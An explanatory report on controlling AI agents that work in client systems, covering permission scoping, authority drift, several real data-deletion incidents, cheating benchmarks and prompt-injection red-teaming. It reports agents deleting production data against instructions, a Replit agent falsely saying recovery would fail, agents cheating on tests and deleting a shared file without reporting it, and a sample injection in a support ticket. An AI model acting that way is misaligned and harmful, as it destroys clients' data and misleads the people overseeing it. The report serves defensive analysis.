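Shi and colleagues tested Progent against hidden instructions in the material that agents read. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded 39.9% of the time without protection and 1.0% with it. On a second benchmark, ASB, the rate fell from 70.3% to 3.9%. The agents still completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. These results come from a deliberately lax setting in which the system approved every expansion of the agent's access. When people reviewed the rules on AgentDojo, no attack succeeded, and only 6% of revisions expanded access and needed approval.

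This is the strongest evidence that narrow permissions don't have to make an agent useless. The main tests used GPT-4o, an old model that attackers could deceive easily, so the reduction looks larger than it would with a more resistant model. With Claude Sonnet 4, the rate fell from 6.8% to 0.5%. Most of the tasks also had a goal that was clear from the request, such as paying a bill or answering a message, which makes them more predictable than finding out why a job fails.

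Progent can't stop harmful actions that its rules allow, and the rules can be wrong. Suppose the first rule allows the agent to rebuild any database the job uses, and the model then narrows that rule to the address in the job's settings. If that address mistakenly points to the live orders database, Progent will still accept the change automatically, because the new rule permits less than the old one. The client can prevent the damage by supplying the test copy's address itself, or by issuing a credential that the live database rejects.

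### How authority drifts

An agent's permissions may start out narrow but widen, or lose their connection to the original request, as work passes through a series of tools or agents. This is called *authority drift*.

An agent's access can also drift over months. Microsoft describes a team that gives an agent a broad read role because its first job seems to need only that. The team later asks the agent to fix the problems it finds, which requires write access. Nobody redesigns the role, and the team ends up granting broader access than it intended. *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) proposes a way to detect this drift from activity records. When an agent uses a new kind of resource, or writes or shares something for the first time, the system looks for a matching grant of authority and reports drift if it finds none. The check doesn't use the agent's prompts,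 so a client could run it on its own records without access to the provider's.

Drift can also happen within a single job. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) illustrates the arithmetic. If authority has an 8% chance of widening at each handoff, the chance that it has widened after $k$ handoffs is

$$1-(1-0.08)^k,$$

which is 22.1% after three and 48.7% after eight. The 8% is an assumption chosen for illustration, and the formula treats every handoff as independent and equally risky.

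In *MasDrift*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) wrote 600 office tasks to test agents in fields such as finance, healthcare and law. In each task, the user asks for some preparation and reserves certain actions for later approval. For example, an agent should check a batch of payments and draft the paperwork but must not pay anyone. The tools for the reserved actions are available throughout, and there is no attacker.

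Single agents carried out a reserved action in 0.4% of tasks. When a supervising agent divided the work among others, the rate was 11.7%. This rate rose from 2.7% with one level of supervision to 19.8% with three. The extra levels raised the share of tasks completed by only 4.6 percentage points.

The first handoff, when the leading agent restated the task for the others, accounted for more than seven in ten of the lost restrictions, so handoffs were not equally risky. Longer chains were more dangerous mainly because more agents could act on an instruction that had already lost its restriction.

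The choice of models also mattered. Teams made up only of GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, carried out reserved actions in 1.0% of tasks under supervision. When Sol led a team of cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano agents, the rate was 24.9%. A provider has good financial reasons to use a mixed team, and a client that had tested only the leading model would underestimate the risk.

Xu and colleagues then compared two defences. The first stored rules based on the user's original request and checked every call against them. The second passed the rules from agent to agent with the work and let each agent narrow but never widen them, the rule that supporters of shared delegation standards favour.

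| Defence | Effect on reserved actions | Necessary calls blocked | Largest loss of completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Check against the original request | Fewer with every model, but not zero | Up to 3.5% | 4.5 percentage points |
| Pass narrowing rules along the chain | None carried out | Up to 54.5% | 36.3 percentage points |

The second defence failed on usefulness because agents couldn't predict what later steps would require and removed permissions that other agents needed. This is a problem with letting models decide how much to narrow permissions, not with the narrowing rule itself. Token exchange doesn't solve this problem. It can record who passed authority to whom, but *Bounded Agents* (2026) points out that it doesn't determine a suitably smaller scope for each handoff.

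The results favour checking calls against the original request, but the tasks were simulated. The researchers also automatically approved every call that the defence referred to a person, so a careful human might have prevented more of the remaining violations. The defence assumes that one system has the original request and can inspect every call. Between companies, it would most naturally run on the client's server, where the client could store the job ticket in a form the server can check. The provider's agents could not then lose the restriction by rephrasing it. But the server can check only calls that reach the client's systems, not what the agents do with the data elsewhere.

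### Fixing the client and letting the task change

Restricting an agent to one client is much easier than restricting what it can reach within that client's systems. The provider knows which client a job is for before it begins, and an ordinary repair never requires another client's data. Using separate credentials for each client, and storing them where an agent working for one client can't reach the others, would enforce this limit whatever the agent tries. Providers have little technical reason to wait for better agents or new standards before doing this.

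No study in this area measures whether an agent's access can be held to one client and one task with a real provider and its clients. The closest is *SudoBench* (2026), which tests agents in a fictional consultancy where using one client project's access for another is always a violation. Its results support using software to enforce every refusal that a program can check. Models also sometimes failed at requests they were authorised to carry out, so a provider that leaves these decisions to the model may get unnecessary refusals as well as violations.

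Restricting an agent to one task works best when the request makes clear what access the agent will need. For open-ended repairs, the client could grant access for investigation and repair separately. Permission to read all six of the client's systems covers 6 of the 30 combinations and lets the agent look for the cause without changing anything. Once the agent has found the cause, the client can add a few minutes' permission to make the one or two changes the agent proposes.

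Read access is also risky because it could expose everything the client stores in those systems. The client might exclude the live database and backups, which would leave four combinations and still let the agent find the fault in the scheduler. If the cause were in the live database, the agent would have to hand the job to a technician. Before relying on such a setup, the client could test it on a few past faults and count how many the agent could have repaired and how many harmful actions the limits would have blocked.

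## Whether destructive actions can be stopped before they take effect

Narrow permissions limit what an agent can destroy, but a repair agent has to change something, and a change to the wrong database can destroy a company's data. People who lost data in three deletions between July 2025 and September 2026 described what happened, and their accounts make it easier to judge which controls would have worked. None of the accounts involves an attacker.

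### Nine seconds at PocketOS

PocketOS is a small company whose software car rental firms use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. It kept its database with a hosting company, Railway, and used a coding tool called Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The AI Incident Database's *Railway API* dates the deletion to 24 April 2026, a Friday. PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gave this account the next day:

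1. The agent was doing a routine task in the *staging* environment, which is a test version of the live system. It ran into a credential that didn't match.
2. It chose to fix the problem by deleting a *volume*, the unit of storage in which Railway keeps a database. Nobody had asked it to delete anything.
3. It looked for a credential that would let it do so, and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created that token to add and remove web addresses.
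4. The agent sent Railway a single request to delete a volume, which it identified only by an ID.
5. The token turned out to work for every operation, including deletion. Railway's server carried out the request without asking for confirmation.
6. The volume held the production database, the live one. Railway stored the volume's backups in the same volume, so they disappeared with it. The deletion took nine seconds.

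Crane then asked the agent why it had done this, and it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked. A model's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence of the cause, though this one fits the rest of the account.

The rental firms suffered most of the immediate harm. On Saturday morning their customers arrived to collect cars, and the firms had no record of them. PocketOS had restored a three-month-old backup, so every booking and account created since then was missing. Crane spent the day helping the firms reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails. Some newer customers were missing from the restored database, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. The rental firms had chosen PocketOS but had no say in which agent it used or where it kept its tokens.

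### What PocketOS recovered and what Railway changed

Reports of the outcome differ, partly because some came out before it was known. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an AI-generated entry in its incident monitor, describes a 30-hour outage and significant data loss. The 30-hour figure probably comes from Crane's post, where it refers to how long he had waited for Railway to tell him whether it could recover the data. By then his customers were working again, with large gaps in their records.

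Railway recovered PocketOS's data. *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, which Abdelwahab wrote for Railway, reports that PocketOS is running again with all its data. Tom's Hardware also reported the recovery. Railway keeps off-site copies in case a data centre fails, whether or not a customer has set up backups. Crane had good reason to think the backups were gone, because the deletion had made them look unavailable in Railway's interface and Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes all its backups.

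Other customers could not have counted on the same result. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API, the interface that programs use, was immediate and permanent. Only people who used Railway's dashboard had 48 hours to undo a deletion.

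Railway now applies the 48-hour delay to deletions made through the API and also delays the deletion of backups. A reply in sungkhum's forum thread *Any changes to protect database backups from volume delete?* confirms the new grace period. Abdelwahab promises to make it clearer how much access each token gives.

Crane and Railway disagree about whether PocketOS could have used a safer token. Crane writes that nobody could limit Railway's tokens by operation, environment or resource. Abdelwahab says users could limit a token to as little as one environment in one project, but the process for creating tokens did not make this obvious. Both may be partly right, because the narrower tokens limited where they worked, and only OAuth, which Railway designed for other companies' applications, is described as offering detailed permissions. A token for managing the live site's web addresses had to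 work in production, so even the narrowest one might have been able to delete the production volume.

### Replit and the 48,000 files

In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, was building an application with an agent from the coding company Replit. He had declared a code freeze, a period in which nobody may change the system. The agent reportedly deleted the production database anyway, on 18 July according to the AI Incident Database's *SaaStr*. SFist (2025) reports that it also ignored an instruction to show all proposed changes before making them.

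Fortune (2025) reports that the agent then wrongly told Lemkin that a *rollback*, which returns a database to an earlier state, would not work. Lemkin tried it anyway and recovered the data. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, he wrote that the rollback did work. A less persistent user might have given up on recoverable data, so a company should get its recovery instructions from the hosting service, not from the agent that caused the loss.

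Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion "unacceptable" and said it should never have been possible. The company began automatically separating development databases from production ones, improved its rollback system and started work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything.

The September 2026 deletion happened on a developer's own Windows computer, while the developer was using Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to repair software that analyses historical stock options. InternetUA's *«Я щось зламав»* (2026) reports that the agent had instructions to work on copies and leave the original files alone. Ten of its 11 repair tasks went well. The last one was to rebuild a "mirror", a copy of the project for testing.

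According to *«Я кое-что сломал». Claude признался после удаления 48 тысяч файлов* (Antipov, 2026), the agent wrote its own script to delete the old copy of the mirror because the existing script could not update it in place. The mirror contained 614 *junctions*, which look like ordinary Windows folders but lead to another place on the disk, in this case the live project. The agent's script followed the junctions and deleted files in the live project, when it should have removed only the junctions themselves.

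The script's log recorded 55,550 deletions in 103 seconds. Of these, 7,332 were files in the old mirror, and the developer believes the other 48,218 belonged to the live project. The script also damaged the project's Git folder, which held the history of earlier versions, and the developer had no up-to-date copy elsewhere. The agent did not report that it had broken something until the script had finished. This account comes from the developer's Reddit post, which has since been deleted, according to TechRadar's *'Do not let programs run commands on your machine'*. Nobody has independently confirmed the scale of the loss.

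| Case | Did a written instruction forbid it? | Main missing control | Data recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| PocketOS | Not explicitly | A barrier between test work and production credentials | All of it, according to Railway |
| Replit | Yes, the freeze and the rule about showing changes | Separate development and production databases | Yes, by rollback |
| 48,000 files | Yes, the originals were to stay unchanged | A check on where each folder really led | No recovery reported |

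### What a written instruction can prevent

The PocketOS agent quoted a rule against running destructive commands in Git, the program that tracks versions of code, unless the user asked for them. The rule did not mention storage volumes. Crane considers the deletion a clear violation. It did go against the rule's purpose, but a more explicit instruction might have helped.

Better-worded instructions would probably not have saved the 48,000 files, because an instruction to protect the originals doesn't work if the agent mistakes them for something else. The agent aimed its script at the copy, so it seems to have been trying to follow its instructions.

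Instructions reduce deliberate rule-breaking. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises with three versions of the prompt. Cheating fell from 33.0% to 8.5% with the strictest version, which listed the forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. However, eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more often after a warning. Some cheating also shifted from searching the web for answers to probing the test's infrastructure, so banning one shortcut may push an agent towards another. The size of the effect may be quite different for deletions, because these exercises had a hidden answer to find.

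### Controls that would have changed the outcome

Ordinary software controls could have prevented or reversed all three deletions. The table gives the probable effect of each control, based on the published accounts.

| Control | PocketOS | Replit | 48,000 files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test work cannot reach production | Prevents it | Prevents it | Prevents it, if the agent can only read the live files |
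| Software finds the true target before checking permission | Prevents it, if the server knows the task is limited to staging | May prevent it | Prevents it |
| Nothing runs until someone or something accepts a preview | Offers a chance to stop it | Offers a chance to stop it | Helps only if the preview lists the real locations |
| A cap on changes per action | No help, as one volume is one change | Depends on what the cap counts | Stops it or limits the loss |
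| Delayed deletion | Makes it reversible | Makes it reversible | Makes it reversible, if the script cannot bypass the delay |
| Backup that the agent cannot reach | Restores the data, as Railway's did | Restores the data | Restores everything up to the last copy |

The first four measures mainly prevent destructive actions, while delayed deletion and backups help a company recover from them. A company needs both, because it may have to recover from mistakes it didn't predict and so couldn't prevent.

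**Separation of test and production access** has to cover everything the agent can reach, including old configuration files and a technician's saved logins. PocketOS had a staging environment, but its agent could read a file containing a production token. In the nightly repair example, the provider would run the agent on a machine whose only credential is for the test copy.

Safer connections don't help if agents can still use an older one. Railway has a server for agents that uses short-lived tokens and a fixed list of tools. Abdelwahab overstates the protection this gives by writing that it makes it impossible for an agent to "go rogue". The PocketOS agent did not use that server, but called the API directly with a token it had found on the computer.

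Isolation on the agent's computer can also be missing or incomplete. Antipov notes that Claude Code's built-in *sandbox*, which restricts the files that commands can reach, does not work on Windows without WSL2, a system for running Linux inside Windows. But WSL2 is not enough by itself. The CyberSec Guru describes another deletion in which a command that an agent ran inside WSL2 reached Windows files outside it.

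**Find the true target.** A command contains a name, and the name may lead somewhere unexpected:

- The PocketOS agent had a volume's ID and guessed that it belonged to staging. The volume belonged to production.
- The file-deletion script had the names of folders inside a test copy. The folders led to the live project.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 sometimes tried to redefine `$HOME`, a setting that normally holds the location of a user's personal folder, so that it would point to a temporary folder. It then deleted the personal folder by mistake. Willison (2026) quotes this explanation from Thibault Sottiaux, who had investigated a handful of such reports.
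- In the nightly repair, a mistyped address would lead to the live orders.

A filter that checks only a command's text can miss all of these. In The CyberSec Guru's case, the safety check searched for dangerous text but found only a placeholder, `$1`. When the command ran, the computer replaced `$1` with a value that made the command delete everything it could reach.

A better check would first work out what the command will affect by filling in any placeholders, following any links and looking up which environment the resulting object belongs to. It would then compare that object with the agent's permissions. For the nightly repair, the client could give the test database a fixed internal label, and the rebuild tool would run only if the database it connected to returned that label. The tool also has to act on the exact object it checked, because a link could change between the check and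 the deletion.

**Showing the effects beforehand.** Many tools can do a *dry run*, which lists what a command would change without changing it. Railway's dashboard similarly collects proposed changes so that a user can review them together before they take effect. A dry run of the file-deletion script would have counted 55,550 files, although the mirror itself contained only 7,332. Software can compare two numbers like these and stop the command without anyone having to read a long list.

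However, the preview has to list the files' real locations. If it had listed each file's path through the mirror, all 55,550 would have looked like part of the copy. An agent can also skip an optional preview, as the Replit agent did when it ignored the instruction to show its changes.

Limiting the size of a single action can reduce the damage an agent does. In *The Day My AI Agent Deleted 29 Git Worktrees*, Gaubert (2026) asked an agent to remove one outdated working copy of a project. Within about 30 seconds, the agent had removed all 29 working copies in use, along with any unsaved work in them. A limit of one deletion would have allowed the requested removal and prevented the mass deletion.

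Limits like this are important because people react too slowly. The file-deletion script removed about 540 files a second, so someone who stopped it after ten seconds would have lost about 5,400. Counting the files before deleting any is better than stopping when the count reaches the limit, because the first files deleted may be the valuable ones. A limit on the number of deletions would not have stopped the PocketOS agent, which deleted only one object. A useful rule there would have considered how much data the volume held or whether a live service was using it.

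### Getting the data back

Delayed deletion removes something from use but keeps its data for a while. In an earlier post, Abdelwahab describes how Railway marks a volume for deletion and calculates when the delay will end. The customer can cancel the deletion until then. The agent can finish its task without waiting for anyone, so the delay has little downside beyond the extra storage.

The delay has to be long enough for someone to notice the deletion. Crane contacted Railway within ten minutes of the PocketOS deletion, but other losses may go unnoticed for days. If an agent deletes an accounting database on a Friday afternoon, a 48-hour window may close on Sunday, before anyone returns to the office. A longer window helped in a case described by Docker, which sells software for isolating programs. An agent that had permission to remove temporary Office files deleted 15 years of family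 photos with a command that bypassed the computer's recycle bin. The owner recovered them because iCloud keeps deleted files for 30 days.

The agent must also be unable to cancel the delay or switch off other protections. A reader of The Daily WTF commented that an agent whose credential can disable deletion protection needs only two requests to delete something instead of one. People also remove protections themselves. Fortune (2026) reports a case in which a deletion went ahead after safety checks that should have prevented it were removed. The user, Grigorev, said he had made mistakes.

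An agent can also destroy data without deleting it. If it sets the price of every order to zero, delayed deletion would not help, and the client needs an earlier copy of the database to restore the prices.

A backup protects against an agent only if the agent's credentials cannot change or delete it. Crane objects to calling Railway's volume backups "backups", because one request destroyed both the original and the copies. The developer who lost 48,000 files had the same problem, because the project's history was in a folder inside the project. It is safer to keep copies in a separate account that the agent cannot access. If the backup system pulls the data from the live database, the agent doesn't need permission to write to the backups.

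A client can judge how well it could recover by the age of its latest usable copy and the time it takes to restore it. With nightly backups, a client can lose almost 24 hours of orders in a deletion. As far as PocketOS knew that weekend, its latest usable copy was three months old.

A client often rents its database from a hosting company, so a provider's agent may depend on settings that neither the client nor the provider has checked. The client can test whether a deletion is reversible by creating a small database, deleting it through the API and trying to restore it. At Railway, a test through the dashboard would have been misleading before the incident, because only deletions made there were delayed.

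### Actions that no backup can reverse

Fully restoring a database brings back the data as it was, but it does not undo what happened outside the database in the meantime, such as the disruption to the rental firms on Saturday.

Some actions do all their harm outside the system. If an agent sends customer records to the wrong company, the client still has its own copy, so restoring a backup does not undo the harm. The client can replace a leaked password but not a customer's medical history. A bank may be able to recall a payment, though this can depend on the recipient's cooperation. If an agent accepts a contract, publishes a price or emails thousands of people, a correction may reduce the harm without removing it.

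These actions need to be prevented, and a short delay can stop some of them. A mail server could hold an agent's messages for ten minutes, or a payment system could hold its transfers until the next morning. The client can cancel anything still waiting, but only if a person or an automatic check, such as a limit on the number of recipients, catches the mistake in time. For the most serious actions, an approval gate can hold the request until someone accepts it.

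Disclosure is harder to delay. If the provider runs the model on its own systems, the records leave the client's environment before the agent writes its first reply, so the client has to limit what the agent reads.

### How far the choice of model helps

Crane argues that PocketOS could not have avoided the deletion by buying a better model, because it was already using the most capable one available. But capability is different from willingness to break rules, which varies widely among current models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages results from 25 scenarios. The scores below come from the tracker and from InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти*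 (2026).

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

If a provider ran one job a night for each of its 40 clients and these rates carried over, GPT-6.2 Astra would cheat about once every three nights and Gemini 3.8 Flash about 25 times a night. The real figures would probably be lower, because a test of cheating has to offer opportunities to cheat and many repairs do not. Still, the gap is large enough that a client should ask which model a provider uses, including the exact version, since cheating rates for the three Google models in the table range from 8.0% to 62.8%.

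Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, explains that Gray Swan counts an agent as cheating if it tampers with the scoring, reaches a goal in a way that defeats its purpose or crosses a boundary it should respect. An agent could cheat by tampering with the scoring without damaging anything, but one scenario involved deletion. An agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared, and it deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using. It then finished without filing a report. A provider's agent could easily do the same in a client's environment, where it may not know who depends on a file.

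A low score is therefore most relevant to cases such as Replit, where an agent ignored a clear instruction. It is much less relevant to the case of the 48,000 files, where the agent made a programming mistake while apparently trying to follow instructions. Models newer than the one at PocketOS have also made such mistakes. Tom's Hardware's *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev's entire profile directory during routine backup* reports one, and its *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory while testing deletion safeguards* reports another.

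The test by Xu and colleagues comes closer to measuring harmful actions directly, because it counted actions that the user had reserved for later approval. Supervised teams of agents took these actions far more often than single agents did, so how a provider organises its agents may matter as much as which model it chooses.

### How often agents destroy data

Zhong, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, analysed 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files by corrupting, deleting or leaking data. This is the largest collection of cases among these sources. The researchers found two underlying problems: users and agents had too little information about what a command would do to the files, and too little control over it. In another version of the paper, they say users must currently choose between unrestricted access, which risks damage,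 and constant requests for permission, which burden them and hold up the agent. The researchers want the *filesystem*, the part of a computer that stores and organises files, to provide the information and control.

The 290 reports show that the problem goes well beyond a few famous cases, but we cannot calculate a rate from them because nobody knows how many jobs agents completed without damage over the same period. People are more likely to post about a dramatic loss than a small one, and a service provider has good reason not to publicise a mistake in a client's database.

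Sottiaux's investigation has a similar limit. It found that the GPT-5.6 deletions most often happened when users had given the agent full access with no sandbox and no automatic review. This is useful evidence of when the mistake does damage, but the investigation doesn't include how many people work that way without losing anything.

A provider and its clients could produce a better estimate of how often agents attempt destructive actions. The client's server can record every destructive request it refuses, and the provider knows how many jobs its agents have done. If the server refused 6 such requests in 2,000 jobs, the rate of attempts would be 0.3%, measured without losing any data. The companies would still have to add any harmful requests the server allowed, which they might discover only when someone needs the missing records.

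## Whether material from another company can take control of the agent

No attacker was involved when agents deleted data at PocketOS and Replit or erased the 48,000 files. But some people may want to misuse a provider's agent, and they can try without a password. In a client environment, the agent reads tickets, documents, logs and replies from tools, and anyone who can write in one of these can attempt prompt injection.

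Suppose a shopper at one of the provider's clients submits a ticket saying that an export of their orders has missing rows. The ticket ends with a request to send the full customer list to an outside email address. A technician would see that a shopper has no right to the list, but an agent might send it because the model receives the ticket together with the provider's own instructions. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) explains that a model processes everything it reads as one stream of text, which may combine several sources.

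The danger is greater when an agent works in another company's systems because the provider doesn't know the people who write the text its agent reads. Inside its own systems, a company can usually tell a manager's instruction from a stranger's message. In a client's ticket system, the provider may see only unfamiliar names. The agent can also access client data that most of those people can't.

An attacker doesn't need to choose a particular victim. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 points out that someone can send the same email to a thousand inboxes and compromise every agent that follows the instructions in it. Similarly, one message submitted through 40 clients' contact forms could reach the same provider's agent 40 times.

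### Why correct permissions do not settle the matter

The shopper's request could succeed even if both companies had set the agent's permissions carefully. The agent needs to read the customer table to find the missing rows, and it needs to send email to answer tickets. Sending the list to a stranger requires only those two permissions. The database receives a valid credential and a permitted query, and the mail server receives a permitted message.

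This is another case of the confused deputy, but the agent here has no excessive access, unlike the purchasing agent in the six agencies' scenario. Rules on individual tool calls could stop the email by fixing the recipient in advance, if somebody knows who the legitimate recipients are.

Stealing data this way takes three capabilities together:

- Access to private data gives the attacker something to steal.
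- Outside content gives the attacker a way to reach the agent.
- A way to send information out delivers the data to the attacker.

Removing any one of them prevents the theft, so Parkinson and colleagues' scheme doesn't let an agent have all three in one session. A repair agent usually needs the first two, so the third is often the easiest to restrict. But companies can easily overlook ways that data can leave. The agent might put private data in a reply to the ticket, in a web request or in a message to another agent that can send email. Dividing the work between one agent that reads tickets and another that reads customer records doesn't help if they pass text to each other freely.

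Sabotage requires only that the agent reads outside content and has permission to change something. Even if a client blocks every outgoing message, text in a ticket could still cause the agent to cancel orders.

### What the tests have measured

Gray Swan ran a public competition in late 2025 to find out how often such attacks work. It worked with AI developers, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models.

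Each participant controlled one piece of material that the agent would read, such as an email or a comment in a program. In most scenarios, participants had to make the agent take a harmful action and hide it from the user. In one, the user asked an assistant to check for urgent emails, and the participant tried to make the assistant mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the summary.

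Participants succeeded in 8,648 attempts, about 3.2% of the total. CAISI's *Insights into AI Agent Security from a Large-Scale Red-Teaming Competition* stresses that participants found at least one successful attack against every model. The success rate ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even Opus 4.5 failed at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results.

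These rates could be too high or too low for a provider's agent. Participants could read the whole conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, whereas someone submitting a ticket would have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues therefore treat the rates as an upper bound for attacks within a single exchange. But most scenarios didn't count an attack as successful if the agent's reply revealed that it had taken the harmful action, even though the client would still be harmed.

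The researchers then took attacks that had worked on one model and tried them on others. Those that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded against each of the other models 44–81% of the time, but none that had worked on Qwen3 VL, a weaker model, succeeded against Opus 4.5. An attacker who doesn't know which model a provider uses can therefore prepare the attack on a strong one. One family of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

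All 13 models are now old. Gray Swan has built a benchmark from later competitions, with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks that had worked well across several models. Anthropic published results from this benchmark on 1 September 2026.

| Model | Success within 1 attempt | Within 10 | Within 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 0.7% | 1.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 3.6% | 4.8% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 4.9% | 6.5% |

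The best model from another developer, Gemini 3.7 Flash, had a rate of 9.2% within 15 attempts, and most others had between 24% and 53%. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, which came out three weeks later, reports that this model matched or beat Opus 5 on every injection test. Anthropic has an interest in these comparisons, but Gray Swan ran the benchmark.

A model's score also depends on the attacks in the test. In July, *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quoted an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5. By September, the benchmark had gained nine scenarios and 670 attacks, and the rate for the same model was 4.8%. Anthropic had also changed how it ran the test, so the new attacks may not explain the whole increase.

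Different tests can rank the same models in opposite orders. Schneier's post gives attack success rates within 15 attempts for OpenAI's three GPT-5.6 models: 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's own average rates for attacks hidden in outside content, where Luna had the lowest rate at 2.94% and Sol the highest at 3.77%. A client choosing between providers on such figures should compare only results from the same test, and preferably do so for more than one test.

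### What happens when an attacker can try again

A person who writes tickets can usually write more than one. If every attempt had the same chance $p$ of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts would be

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

Published results for repeated attempts show how well this formula holds. The Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the Opus 4.6 figures come from VentureBeat. The rows come from different tests, so they don't show which model is safest.

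| Model | One attempt | Repeated attempts, measured | Repeated attempts, by the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 33.6% in 10 | 38.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4.7% | 63% in 100 | 99.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, controlling a computer screen | 17.8% | 78.6% in 200 | Almost 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% in 15 | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% in 15 | 1.5% |

The measured rates rise more slowly than the formula predicts, probably because nearly every attempt fails in some scenarios while attempts soon succeed in others. Even so, 15 attempts raised the rate at least tenfold for both newer models. The rate also depends on the type of work. Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment, but attacks often succeeded when it controlled a computer screen.

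Attackers can also improve between attempts. Gray Swan trained an automated attacker on 40 coding scenarios, then gave it 200 attempts at each one. Anthropic reports that it succeeded against Fable 5.1 in 56.9% of attempts, and at least once in 38 of the 40 scenarios. With *probes*, which check tool results for suspicious text before the model acts on them, it succeeded in only 12.8% of attempts, but still at least once in 36 scenarios. Anthropic calls this test highly permissive because real attackers can't normally practise on the system they plan to attack, and repeated failures may expose them.

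All of the successful attacks in the run without probes were on an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. Anthropic's safety filters had redirected about 64% of requests to that model because the requests looked like possible hacking. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. This doesn't prove that Fable 5.1 would have resisted the others, because the filters may have removed the most dangerous ones. Since a filter can send requests to a different model, a client should ask which model takes over, as well as which model the provider normally uses.

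Better protection is possible in narrower settings. Anthropic tested browser agents with ten attack attempts in each of 110 environments. Without safeguards, 2.6% of attempts against Fable 5.1 succeeded. None succeeded after Anthropic added the probes and a second check that blocks potentially dangerous actions. However, Anthropic had developed the attacks against an older model, so the test doesn't show what an attacker who adapts to the new safeguards could do.

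Gray Swan is running a three-week contest with large prizes for injection attacks on complete agents of the kind companies use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes it as the largest and most realistic challenge of its kind so far. The contest's results should be more useful to a client than tests of models alone, because a provider's other safeguards also affect what an attack can achieve.

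### Limiting what a successful attack can do

A detector has to recognise each attack, but a defence that limits an attack's effects can work even if the model treats everything in the ticket as true. The main method for limiting effects is *information-flow control*, which labels data by origin and uses the labels to determine where the data may go and what it may influence.

*SPA* (2026) describes two kinds of label. A *confidentiality* label records who may receive the data, and an *integrity* label records how far to trust it. Software combines the labels of everything the model has read and checks each action against the result. In the simplest version, each piece of data $i$ has a confidentiality label $C_i$ of 1 if it must stay with the client and 0 if anyone may see it. Its integrity label $I_i$ is 1 if it comes from someone entitled to give instructions and 0 if it doesn't. The combined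 label is then

$$C=\max_i C_i, \qquad I=\min_i I_i.$$

One private record therefore makes the whole context private, and one untrusted ticket makes it untrusted.

The outside email address in the shopper's ticket would travel through such a system as follows:

1. The client's support manager assigns the ticket to the agent. The manager's instruction has $C=0$ and $I=1$.
2. The agent reads the ticket, which has $C=0$ and $I=0$ because a shopper wrote it. The email address inside the ticket gets the same label. The agent's combined label is now $C=0$, $I=0$.
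3. The agent reads the customer table to find the missing rows. The table has $C=1$ and $I=1$, which changes the combined label to $C=1$, $I=0$.
4. The model accepts the false instruction and asks the mail tool to send the customer list to the address.
5. Before the mail tool runs, ordinary software checks the request. The client's rules require a trusted source for any new recipient, and the address still has the integrity label 0 that it received in step 2. The rules also forbid sending private data to anyone outside the client's approved list. Either rule is enough to block the message.

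Copying or rewording the address doesn't remove its label, because the software treats everything the model writes after step 2 as untrusted. The attacker has deceived the model but doesn't receive the list.

The agent can still use the ticket to find out which export failed. Zhou and Zhang distinguish information that may influence a decision from the authority to approve it. A document can supply facts and a trusted directory can supply evidence of the right recipient, but neither can approve an additional disclosure. The agent could therefore reply to the shopper at the address in the client's own records and ignore the one in the ticket.

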